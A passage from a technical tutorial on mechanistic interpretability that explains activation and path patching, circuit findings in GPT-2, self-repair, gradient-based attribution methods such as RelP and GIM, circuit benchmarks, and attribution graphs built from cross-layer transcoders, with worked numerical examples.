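Patching a component changes the input of everything after it. If patching head A lowers the logit of "Austin", A may write to the output directly, or it may affect head B, which writes to the output. Path patching separates these cases by changing what A sends to one chosen target while the heads in between keep their original values.

To test the path from A to B, researchers run the clean prompt but let B read A's counterfactual output. B and the layers after it then recompute. If the answer suffers, B depends on A. To test the direct path from A to the output, they change only A's contribution to the final residual stream and keep B as it was. The number of possible paths is very large, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with coarse patches of the residual stream and using path patching last. (Researchers can also estimate many patches at once from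 gradients.)

### Where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact

Two studies from 2022 established much of this practice. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, retrieves facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", instead of writing a second prompt. They then restored activations from the run without noise, one at a time, and measured the probability of the right answer.

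Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered this probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at only the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points at layer 15. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. When the researchers restored the stream in early layers but kept the later MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values, most of the recovery disappeared.

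Using causal tracing, a form of activation patching, Kevin Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also changed the facts the model produced by editing the weights of one such MLP. However, Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that this kind of editing works even in layers where causal tracing doesn't locate the fact. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

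### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced a whole circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. The task, indirect object identification, is to complete sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, if a sentence first mentions Mary and John going to a store and then continues "John gave a drink to", the right next word is "Mary". The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

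The researchers worked backwards from the output. For each head, they patched only its direct path to the logits, using activations from a version of the sentence with three unrelated names. Three heads in the last few layers strongly raised the logit difference. These "Name Movers" attend mostly to "Mary" and copy whatever name they attend to. Patching the paths into the Name Movers' queries revealed four earlier heads that make the Name Movers attend less to "John". These "S-Inhibition" heads depend on heads that detect the repeated name.

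The final circuit has 26 heads. When the researchers replaced all other heads with their averages, the logit difference stayed within 0.46 of the original, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. They left the MLPs in place, and the model could not do the task without the MLPs after the first layer, so the circuit explains only the heads' part of the computation.

The circuit also suggested a way to make the model fail. If the model relies on detecting repetition, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra mention of "John" instead, the share was 0.4%.

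But the account was incomplete. If it were complete, the circuit and the full model would behave alike whenever the same heads were removed from both. They did for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left their logit differences up to 3.09 apart, 87% of the original logit difference.

### Later layers that make up for the loss

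When Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. This effect, called self-repair, makes an important component look unimportant.

Dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so rewards redundancy, may contribute to self-repair, but it can't be the only cause. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a model with 7 billion parameters that was trained without dropout. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, layer 20 contributed much more to the answer.

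Researchers detect self-repair by comparing a component's direct effect, which is how much its output adds to the logit of the right token, with how far that logit falls when the component is ablated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 whose ablation lowers the logit by only 0.2, because later parts of the model make up the other 0.3.

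Some of this repair requires no backup head. The normalisation step before the logits divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by less and every remaining contribution grows. If S is the divisor before ablation and S′ the divisor after it, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

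If the original logit is 10, the ratio is 1.02 and the direct effect falls by 0.5, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale therefore hides nearly two fifths of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this mechanism.

Self-repair varies too much for researchers to correct for it with a fixed factor. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 70% from the Hydra work, which would leave most important heads visible. But across several model families, Rushing and Nanda found that the amount varied greatly between heads and between tokens for the same head. On some tokens, ablating a helpful head even improved the prediction. The safer test is therefore to ablate a component together with its likely backups.

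### Scores and corruptions that mislead

The same patch can look large or small depending on the metric. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference between two possible answers. If the difference was −6, the probability of the first answer rises from 0.25% to 1.8%. If it was −1, the probability rises from 27% to 73%. Accuracy is worse than probability, because it assigns the whole effect to whichever component happens to make the first answer more likely than the second. Heimersheim and Nanda usually trust the logit difference most, and Arora and colleagues used it in 2026 to compare singular and plural verbs on paired sentences.

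The logit difference can be misleading too. In the Dallas example, it starts at −2 on the counterfactual run. A patch that damages the model so that it favours neither city brings the difference to 0, which scores as (0 + 2) / 6 = 33% restored. Looking at the two logits separately reveals the problem, because "Sacramento" has fallen but "Austin" hasn't risen.

Some heads also reduce the model's preference for the right answer. Wang and colleagues found two "Negative Name Movers" that lower the logit of the name they attend to. A circuit that leaves out such heads along with some of the helpful ones can match the full model's score because the omissions cancel out.

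The choice of corruption can affect results as much as the choice of metric. Meng and colleagues report that their findings held up under different noise settings. But Heimersheim and Nanda cite a 2023 study in which the model still recovered the correct fact under slightly weaker noise, leaving nothing for patching to restore. They prefer to use a matched second prompt, which changes a known property and keeps activations closer to normal. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which applies patching to code, treats a result as evidence that the patched activation contributes under one set-up, rather than as an explanation of the model's algorithm.

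### Activations the model never produces

Patching is evidence about the model's normal behaviour only if the patched state resembles one the model could reach by itself. Even a value taken from a real run can create a combination that the model wouldn't normally produce, such as when a head writes "Texas" into a residual stream where everything else represents "Oakland".

Swapping only some coordinates of an activation can move it outside the region where natural activations lie. Suppose all natural activations lie within a distance of 1 from the origin, including (1, 0) and (0, 1). Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), at a distance of 1.41. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that for almost any shape of the natural region, some swaps of this kind must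 produce points outside it. They also tested three common methods, including SAE reconstructions, on real models and found that each moved activations measurably away from the natural distribution.

This isn't always harmful. If the unnatural part of the activation doesn't affect later computation, the output is the same as without it. The danger is that a patch can change the output as the researcher predicted by activating a route the model doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues reduced the shift away from natural activations by penalising it when they trained an intervention, but they present this as a first step.

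A simpler check is to compare patched activations with recorded ones, although this takes many recordings. Guo and colleagues found that steering edits lay almost entirely outside the space spanned by the observed activations. But each of their groups had at most 11 prompts, whose activations span at most 10 of several thousand dimensions, so nearly any direction would have given this result.

### A patch that works through a dormant path

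If a concept corresponds to a direction v of length 1, researchers can swap only the part of the activation along v. They take the dot product of each run's activation with v, then add the difference times v to the activation they want to change. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the swap can succeed even if the model doesn't use v to represent the concept.

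Their toy network copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no connection to the output, and the second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero. So the input reaches the output only through the third unit.

Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in the value from a run on 5, along the direction halfway between the first two units, (0.71, 0.71, 0). The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output of the run on 5, although the patch doesn't change the third unit, which normally carries the input to the output. The first unit's value differs between the two runs, and the patch writes part of that difference into the second unit.

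Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. They trained a direction to carry the order of the names using distributed alignment search, which looks for directions whose swap changes the output as intended. In an MLP that contributes little to the circuit, swapping along this direction cut the logit difference by 46.7%. Swapping the entire MLP activation should do at least as much if the MLP carries the name order, but it increased the difference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore, the effect of swapping along it fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, as its effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

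Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They apply the removal check to the toy network's third unit, which does carry the input. Patching along that unit from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1 gives an output of 5, but only 1.8 after the removal, so the check would wrongly reject this unit.

That 1.8 comes from using the remaining part of the direction without rescaling it to length 1. With rescaling, the output is 5 again. The same is true of the misleading direction, so both directions pass the check with rescaling and fail it without. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the check can't identify the correct direction in this toy network, although their calculation doesn't quite show why.

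The reply's argument is stronger on GPT-2. The MLP patch changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. When they repeated the experiment, they got about 4% for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that shifts the logits halfway still matters. Both groups' results locate the name order in the residual stream rather than in this MLP. In practice, it is worth swapping the whole component as well, and being suspicious if one direction has a large effect and the whole component has none.

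### When two components change together

Circuit diagrams combine measurements made one component at a time. If patching a head lowers the logit difference by 0.5, the diagram implies that the head would still contribute about 0.5 after an earlier head changed. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) points out that single patches generally can't test this. The extreme case is an OR, where either of two heads can produce the answer alone, so breaking one has no effect but breaking both destroys the answer.

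Their test needs four measurements. Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 with both heads clean, 3.5 with only the later head replaced, and 3.0 with only the earlier head replaced while the later one is held at its clean value. If the effects add up, replacing both heads should give 2.5. If it gives 2.9, replacing the earlier head has reduced the later head's effect from 0.5 to 0.1, so the interaction is 0.4.

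Kadu and colleagues ran this test on the S-Inhibition and Name Mover heads in GPT-2 small. In the median run, changing the S-Inhibition head altered the Name Mover's effect by 2.62% of its typical size, though the change reached 17.4% in a single case. The interaction was also small for all eight sentence templates in a preregistered replication. These results support adding up the heads' effects, but only when the researchers set the heads' outputs by hand. The test doesn't cover the S-Inhibition heads' main role in the circuit, which is to change what the Name Movers attend to.

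Single patches could not have predicted this result. When Kadu and colleagues fitted a flexible formula to the single-patch data and used it to predict the interactions, its median error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for assuming no interaction. They recommend measuring the missing combinations directly, which takes two more runs for each pair of replacement values. They also recommend choosing the metric and success criteria before looking at the results.

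## Gradient estimates and automatic circuit search

Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for every component it tests. That is manageable for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. But Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 MLP neurons, or about 3.7 million neuron values across eight token positions. At 50 runs a second, patching each value once would take 20 hours for a single pair of prompts. There are even more connections between components, and *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) puts their number in the billions for large models. Researchers therefore estimate the effects of most patches and use the estimates to search for circuits automatically.

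### Estimating a patch from a gradient

The standard estimate is attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed. Let m be the metric, such as the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento", and let a be one component's activation. If m changes roughly in a straight line as a changes, then

m(a_patch) ≈ m(a_clean) + (a_patch − a_clean) · ∂m/∂a,

where ∂m/∂a is the gradient at the clean value. Subtracting m(a_clean) gives the estimated effect of the patch:

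estimated effect = (a_patch − a_clean) · ∂m/∂a.

For example, the hypothetical neuron from an earlier section has a value of 6 on the Dallas prompt and 4 on the Oakland prompt. If the gradient is 0.1, patching in the Oakland value should change the metric by −2 × 0.1 = −0.2.

This is fast because one backward pass, the same computation that training uses, gives the gradient for every activation at once. Two forward passes (one per prompt) and one backward pass therefore cover all 3.7 million neuron values.

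Edge attribution patching does the same for connections. To score the edge from component i to component j, it multiplies the change in i's output by the gradient of the metric with respect to j's input. The backward pass has already computed that gradient, so each edge requires only one more dot product.

The estimate's accuracy depends on the model and the component. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) found it accurate for most SAE latents in the small model Pythia-70M, but too low in the first MLP and the early residual stream. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle et al., 2025) compared it with exact patching on 100 pairs of prompts from the task with Mary and John. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the estimates had almost no correlation with the exact results (0.006).

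### When the metric stops responding

A simple example shows the main failure. Suppose the metric is min(v, 1), and v goes from 0 to 3. The metric rises from 0 to 1, so the true effect is 1. At v = 3 the metric is flat, so the gradient is 0 and the estimate is 3 × 0 = 0, which misses the component's effect completely. At v = 0 the gradient is 1, so the estimate is 3 × 1 = 3, three times the true effect.

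Integrated gradients multiply the change in value by the average gradient between the two values. Here the gradient is 1 for the first third of the way and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/3 and the estimate is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is correct. In practice, researchers sample the gradient at a few points. With ten points at 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 3, the gradient is 1 at three of them, so the estimate is 3 × 3/10 = 0.9.

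Each point needs its own backward pass. Marks and colleagues moved each component's activation from one value to the other, and two components could not share a run if one feeds into the other. The number of passes therefore also grows with the depth of the model. A faster version moves the input embeddings instead and averages each component's gradients over ten runs, using the same ten runs for all components.

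### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the formula for attribution patching but changes how the backward pass treats nonlinear operations. It treats each one as multiplication by a factor frozen at its current value. For example, at v = 3, min(v, 1) equals v × 1/3. With the 1/3 frozen, the estimated change in output when v goes from 0 to 3 is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is correct and needs only one gradient.

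For Llama 3.1, Arora and colleagues froze three things:

- the number by which the normalisation step divides the residual stream
- the factor σ(x) in the MLP's activation function, x · σ(x)
- the attention weights

The MLPs in this model also multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the same input, which makes the gradient estimate of that input's effect twice as large as it should be. Edin and colleagues give an example that amounts to multiplying 4x by 5x. At x = 3 the product is 12 × 15 = 180, so setting x to zero lowers it by 180. But the gradient is 120, which predicts a fall of 3 × 120 = 360. RelP's half rule divides the gradient by two at such multiplications. Without it, a path through five of these MLPs would get 32 times the score it should.

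Arora and colleagues prove that with these changes the inputs' scores add up exactly to the output if the comparison value is zero. With other comparison values, RelP can do worse than the plain gradient. For example, if v goes from 3 to 2, min(v, 1) stays at 1. The plain gradient correctly predicts no change, but RelP predicts a fall of 1/3.

The case for RelP is mostly empirical, and it is strong for MLPs. For MLPs in GPT-2 Large, RelP's estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with exact patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. The gains were smaller for attention outputs. In Arora and colleagues' experiments, RelP selected better components than integrated gradients in almost every setting, and it used one backward pass instead of ten. It had no advantage for SAE latents in the residual stream.

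Gradient estimates that treat attention weights as constant in the backward pass also omit effects that come from changing those weights. The S-Inhibition heads in GPT-2 small work mainly by changing what the Name Mover heads attend to, so these estimates leave out most of their effect.

### A circuit search step by step

Most automatic searches follow the same procedure:

1. Choose pairs of prompts and a metric.
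2. Score every node or edge on each pair, and average the scores.
3. Keep the nodes or edges whose scores exceed a threshold in absolute value.
4. Ablate everything else and run the model on prompts that the search did not use.
5. Measure how much of the behaviour remains, then repeat with other thresholds.

Two scores usually summarise the result. If m(M) is the average metric for the full model, m(C) its value when only the circuit is intact, and m(∅) its value when everything is ablated, then

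faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

The completeness score uses the same formula, but ablates the circuit and leaves everything outside it (M∖C) intact:

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, somewhat confusingly, a completeness of 0. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the full model, 0.5 with everything ablated, 3.3 with only the circuit and 1.2 with only the rest. Then faithfulness is 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8 and completeness is 0.7 / 3.5 = 0.2. (These scores also depend on the kind of ablation.)

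Arthur Conmy and colleagues published an early automatic search method, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), in 2023. It works backwards from the output, patching one edge at a time and permanently removing the edge if the output hardly changes. Each decision takes at least one run of the model. Edge attribution patching instead scores all edges at once in the intact model.

The two methods can disagree when a model has backup components. In the earlier example, either of two heads can bring "Texas" to the last position, so a method that scores each edge with the model intact may discard both and lose the answer. ACDC removes the first head, then keeps the second because removing it too would lose the answer. The resulting circuit is faithful but scores poorly on completeness, because the discarded head can still produce the answer. The search order alone determines which head is kept.

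### Circuits made of SAE latents

Marks and colleagues applied this kind of search to SAE latents. Their SAEs left between 1% and 15% of the variance in activations unexplained, so they wrote each activation as the SAE's reconstruction plus the error and made the error its own node. This leaves the model's computation unchanged, and the search can measure how much a behaviour depends on the parts of the activations that the SAEs didn't capture.

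| Method | Units | How it scores them | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Edges between heads and MLPs | Exact patches, one after another | At least one run per edge |
| Edge attribution patching | Edges between heads and MLPs | Change in activation times gradient | Two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair |
| Sparse feature circuits | SAE latents, error terms and their edges | Integrated gradients | Ten gradient steps, repeated through the depth of the model |

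They tested their circuits on subject–verb agreement, which has since become a standard benchmark. It has four sentence types:

| Sentence type | Example | Correct verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

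The second prompt in each pair changes the relevant noun from singular to plural or the reverse, so that the other verb form becomes correct. In Arora and colleagues' version, the search uses 300 pairs for each type, and 40 more test the circuit. The metric is the difference between the logits of the two verb forms.

In Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 nodes were enough for most of the model's performance. A circuit made of individual coordinates of the activations needed about 1,500 to explain half of it. This comparison favours the latents, because a single error node holds an entire vector. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream badly damaged performance, while removing those for attention and MLPs did less harm. (Arora and colleagues later found much smaller circuits by using RelP on actual MLP neurons.)

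Circuits that people can read may also explain much less than these totals suggest. For agreement across a relative clause, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until only 86 nodes were left to label by hand. These nodes formed a sensible mechanism, in which some latents detect the subject's number, others detect the start of the clause, and others promote the matching verb form. But the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21.

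### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues also used a circuit to change what a classifier relies on. They trained the classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so profession and gender predicted the labels equally well. On a balanced set, the classifier identified the profession correctly 61.9% of the time, and its output matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time.

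The search found a circuit of 67 latents. The researchers looked at the texts that activated each latent and the words it promoted, and judged 55 of the latents irrelevant to the task, such as those that promote female-associated language in women's biographies. Ablating these 55 had a large effect:

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
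| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 latents ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Ablated, then retrained on the same data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Chance agreement with gender is 50%, so the edit removed nearly all dependence on it. The edit needed no labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. Selecting 55 latents using such labels gave the same 88.5% accuracy on profession. The researchers had set up the gender cue themselves, though, so it is less clear whether someone would recognise an unexpected cue in a larger model.

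### Scores on a common benchmark

Different papers use different models, prompts and ablations, which makes their circuits hard to compare. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark fixes these choices, with four models ranging from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B and four tasks: the Mary and John task, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Each method produces circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's edges, and the benchmark calculates two scores from their faithfulness.

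- **CPR** (circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. Higher is better.
- **CMD** (circuit–model distance) is the area between that curve and 1. Lower is better.

If faithfulness were 0.6 over half of the range and 1.4 over the other half, CPR would be a respectable 1.0, but CMD would be 0.4. A circuit can exceed a faithfulness of 1 by leaving out components that work against the right answer. This improves its CPR but worsens its CMD, for which lower is better, so CMD is the better measure for explaining what the model does.

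Edin and colleagues' GIM method has the highest average CPR in the published comparisons, at 2.13. Edge attribution patching scores 0.93, or 1.56 with integrated gradients over the inputs, and random circuits score 0.27. On CMD, GIM does about as well as integrated gradients.

GIM freezes the normalisation factor and halves gradients at multiplications, much like RelP, but it doesn't freeze the attention weights. Instead it tries to correct for a kind of self-repair inside attention. Suppose a head gives two positions a weight of 0.5 each, and both carry the same information. Lowering one attention score shifts weight to the other position, so the output doesn't change and the gradient is zero, even though the head depends on the two together. GIM flattens the attention weights during the backward pass, which gives some other positions more weight and keeps the gradient from vanishing. Edin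 and colleagues chose the amount of flattening by experiment and acknowledge that a real change may not affect all the redundant positions at once.

Exact patching of single edges would also miss this redundancy. The benchmark has results for exact edge patching on three combinations of model and task. Exact patching has CPR scores of 2.30, 1.21 and 0.85 on these, and GIM has scores of 2.24, 2.02 and 2.47. So a method can closely match the effects of single patches and still not find the best circuit.

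*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark. One team averaged the scores of four search methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 for GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients over the inputs. Another team noticed that some edges help on certain prompts and hurt on others, so they resampled the training prompts and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign. Together with a better selection procedure, this gave CMD scores of 0.08 or less in eight of nine cases. In the ninth, multiple-choice questions on Llama 3.1, the score was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain edge attribution patching.

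RelP's advantage nearly disappears on this benchmark. Its average CMD on Llama 3.1 is 0.08, the same as plain edge attribution patching's. One likely reason is that the benchmark's units are whole heads and MLPs, and both methods already score 0.01 or better on the Mary-and-John task and arithmetic. On the harder science questions, which leave more room for improvement, RelP's CMD is 0.15 and plain edge attribution patching's is 0.18.

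### Searching without a backward pass

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that finds circuits without running gradients back through the whole model. It records activations on many texts, then uses regression to predict each component's activations from those of earlier components. An L1 penalty sets most of the regression weights to zero, and the remaining ones become the edges of the circuit. On 16 small networks with known circuits and on the Mary-and-John task, the method recovered the edges about as accurately as edge attribution patching and took less time.

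The speed matters most for SAE latents, but the number of weights to fit grows with the square of the dictionary's width, so connecting two dictionaries of 65,000 latents means fitting about 4 billion weights. The edges are also only statistical, so if two latents usually occur together, the regression may select the one the model doesn't use. Yin and colleagues present the result as a map of dependencies and don't claim that it measures causal effects, so the map is best used to choose candidates for patching.

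*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) instead traces one prompt at a time to find why each attention head attends where it does. Its method, ACC++, splits the input to a head into contributions from earlier components along particular directions. It removes the most important contributions from the calculation until the head would no longer attend to the chosen token, then does the same for the heads that supplied them. This needs one forward pass and no second prompt. On the Mary-and-John task in Gemma-2-2B, the average circuit had 215 edges, compared with about 7,100 for an earlier version of the method.

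Tracing single prompts also reveals differences that averaging over many prompts would hide. The circuit changed with the order of the two names in GPT-2 small and with details of the wording in a small Pythia model. A language model wrote a description of each edge, and a statistical test checked whether the description picked out the right texts. The test was passed by 63% of the descriptions for GPT-2 small and 31% of those for Gemma-2-2B.

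The ACC++ trace for Gemma-2-2B on a version of the Dallas prompt shows information about "state" moving to "containing", where it then helps an attention head connect "containing" with "Dallas". RelP would hide this kind of step because it freezes attention weights. But every edge in an ACC++ circuit ends at an attention head, so the trace cannot show how an MLP might turn "Dallas" into "Texas".

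## Attribution graphs and replacement models

Attribution graphs cover the MLP steps that ACC++ leaves out. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's MLPs with a sparse dictionary and calculated how much each latent contributed to other latents and to the output on a single prompt. In the companion paper, Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

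### A dictionary that does the work of an MLP

An SAE describes the activation at one point in the model, so researchers tracing a latent before an MLP to a latent after it still have to go through thousands of neurons. A transcoder avoids this by learning to predict the MLP's output from its input, so its latents can replace the neurons. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) tested transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least on par with SAEs in sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

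Training a separate transcoder for each layer can produce long chains of near-duplicate latents. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one path had seven steps, all of them latents for Copenhagen. This may happen because the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer in many models, so a model has to keep amplifying old information to keep it from becoming too small relative to new information.

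Ameisen and colleagues therefore used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its latents reads the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If x_ℓ is the stream at layer ℓ, the latent values a_ℓ and the predicted MLP output ŷ_ℓ are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = W_dec,1→ℓ a₁ + W_dec,2→ℓ a₂ + … + W_dec,ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ.

Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty for each latent of

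λ · tanh(c · ‖W_dec‖ · a).

Here a is the latent's value, ‖W_dec‖ is the combined length of its decoder directions, and the researchers set λ and c. The tanh function levels off at 1, so increasing its input from 0.1 to 0.2 almost doubles the penalty, but increasing it from 3 to 6 adds less than 1%. The penalty therefore comes closer to counting active latents than an L1 penalty does, and it puts little pressure on strongly active latents to shrink.

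On the Copenhagen prompt, the CLT reduced the average path from input to output from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But CLTs are large, because each latent needs a decoder direction for every layer it writes to. The largest CLT for a small 18-layer research model had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million latents, with an average of 235 active per token and an error of about 21.7%.

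### The replacement model

Replacing all the MLP outputs with the CLT's predictions produces a replacement model. Attention still runs as usual, so an error in one layer changes what the later layers receive. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Even so, a replacement model that often gives a different answer is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer.

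For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local* replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention weights and the numbers by which its normalisation steps divide the stream, and hold both fixed. They also add the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's prediction at every layer and token.

With the errors added, all activations and logits match the original model's exactly by construction. Even a CLT that predicted zero everywhere would produce this match, because the errors would then equal the full MLP outputs. The more important questions are how much of the answer comes from latents and whether the original model computes it in the same way.

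### Why the effects add up

Freezing the attention weights and normalisation denominators makes direct effects between latents linear, so doubling one latent's value doubles its direct contribution to the input of another. With fixed attention weights, a head adds up transformed copies of the residual stream in fixed proportions. Normalisation becomes division by a constant. No path passes through the original MLPs, because the latents and error terms supply their outputs, so the only nonlinear step left is each latent's own threshold.

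The edge from latent s to latent t has the weight

A_s→t = a_s · Σ_ℓ d_s,ℓᵀ J_ℓ e_t.

Here a_s is the source's value, d_s,ℓ is its decoder direction for layer ℓ, and e_t is the target's row of encoder weights. The sum runs from the source's layer to the last layer before the target's. J_ℓ, the Jacobian of the frozen model, combines all the routes from the source's position to the target's through attention heads and the residual stream.

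For example, suppose a "Texas" latent at the token "Dallas" has a value of 2, and one head at the token "is" gives "Dallas" an attention weight of 0.5. If the head transforms the latent's decoder direction into a vector whose dot product with the encoder row of a "say Austin" latent is 0.8, the edge weight is 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. If "capital" latents add 0.7 and reconstruction errors add 0.2, the total input to the "say Austin" latent is 1.7. If that latent's threshold is 1.2, the input exceeds it, so the latent's value is also 1.7.

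Removing the "Texas" latent lowers that input to 0.9, below the threshold. The "say Austin" latent then turns off, dropping from 1.7 to 0, a change more than twice the edge weight. Edge weights therefore divide a latent's input among its sources, but they can poorly predict the effect of removing one source.

### How much of the answer the graph accounts for

The nodes of an attribution graph are the token embeddings, the active latents at each position, the reconstruction errors and the output logits. An error node has no incoming edges, so any path traced backward from the output stops if it reaches one.

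Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much this matters. For both, they first take the absolute values of the edges into each node and rescale them to sum to 1. *Completeness* is the share of these inputs that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight on nodes that influence the output strongly. (It is unrelated to the ablation test of the same name, and the best score is 1.) The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt. If a path has three steps and 20% of the input at each step comes from errors, completeness is 0.8 but the replacement score is 0.8³ ≈ 0.51.

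On one example prompt, the CLT for the 18-layer model had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Separate transcoders for each layer had 0.78 and 0.37. Both left a similar amount unexplained at each step, but the CLT's paths had fewer steps and so included fewer unexplained parts.

### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is to remove the unimportant ones. If A is the matrix of rescaled edge weights, the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length is

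B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

Suppose the "Austin" logit gets 40% of its input directly from a "Texas" latent and 60% from a "say Austin" latent, which gets half of its own input from "Texas". The influence of "Texas" on the answer is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The default pruning settings keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This usually leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. On one acronym prompt, the default settings kept 55 nodes and gave a completeness of 0.70, while looser settings kept 236 nodes and gave 0.87.

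Researchers then label each remaining latent by reading the texts that activate it, and group similar latents by hand into "supernodes". Another acronym prompt activated three latents for the word "digital" in different contexts. The researchers grouped them together because only the initial "D" mattered for the answer.

Researchers need to group latents because large dictionaries split a single concept across many of them. When Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during", no latent was active on all twelve. They tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has since proposed an automatic method to reduce the manual work. As long as people choose the groups, two researchers could draw different diagrams from the same graph. But Lindsey and colleagues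 chose their groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

### From Dallas to Austin

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" latents feed "Texas" latents, and "capital" latents feed a group that promotes the names of capitals. Both routes lead to latents that promote "Austin". The graph also has direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin", which are the evidence for a shortcut alongside the two-step route through "Texas".

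Lindsey and colleagues then tested this account in the original model. To inhibit a group, they set its latents to a negative multiple of their usual values, because setting them to zero often had too little effect. They computed the resulting MLP outputs over a range of layers, held those outputs fixed, and then ran the later layers.

- **Inhibiting "Dallas"** weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" latents but barely changed the "say a capital" ones. The model named the capitals of other states.
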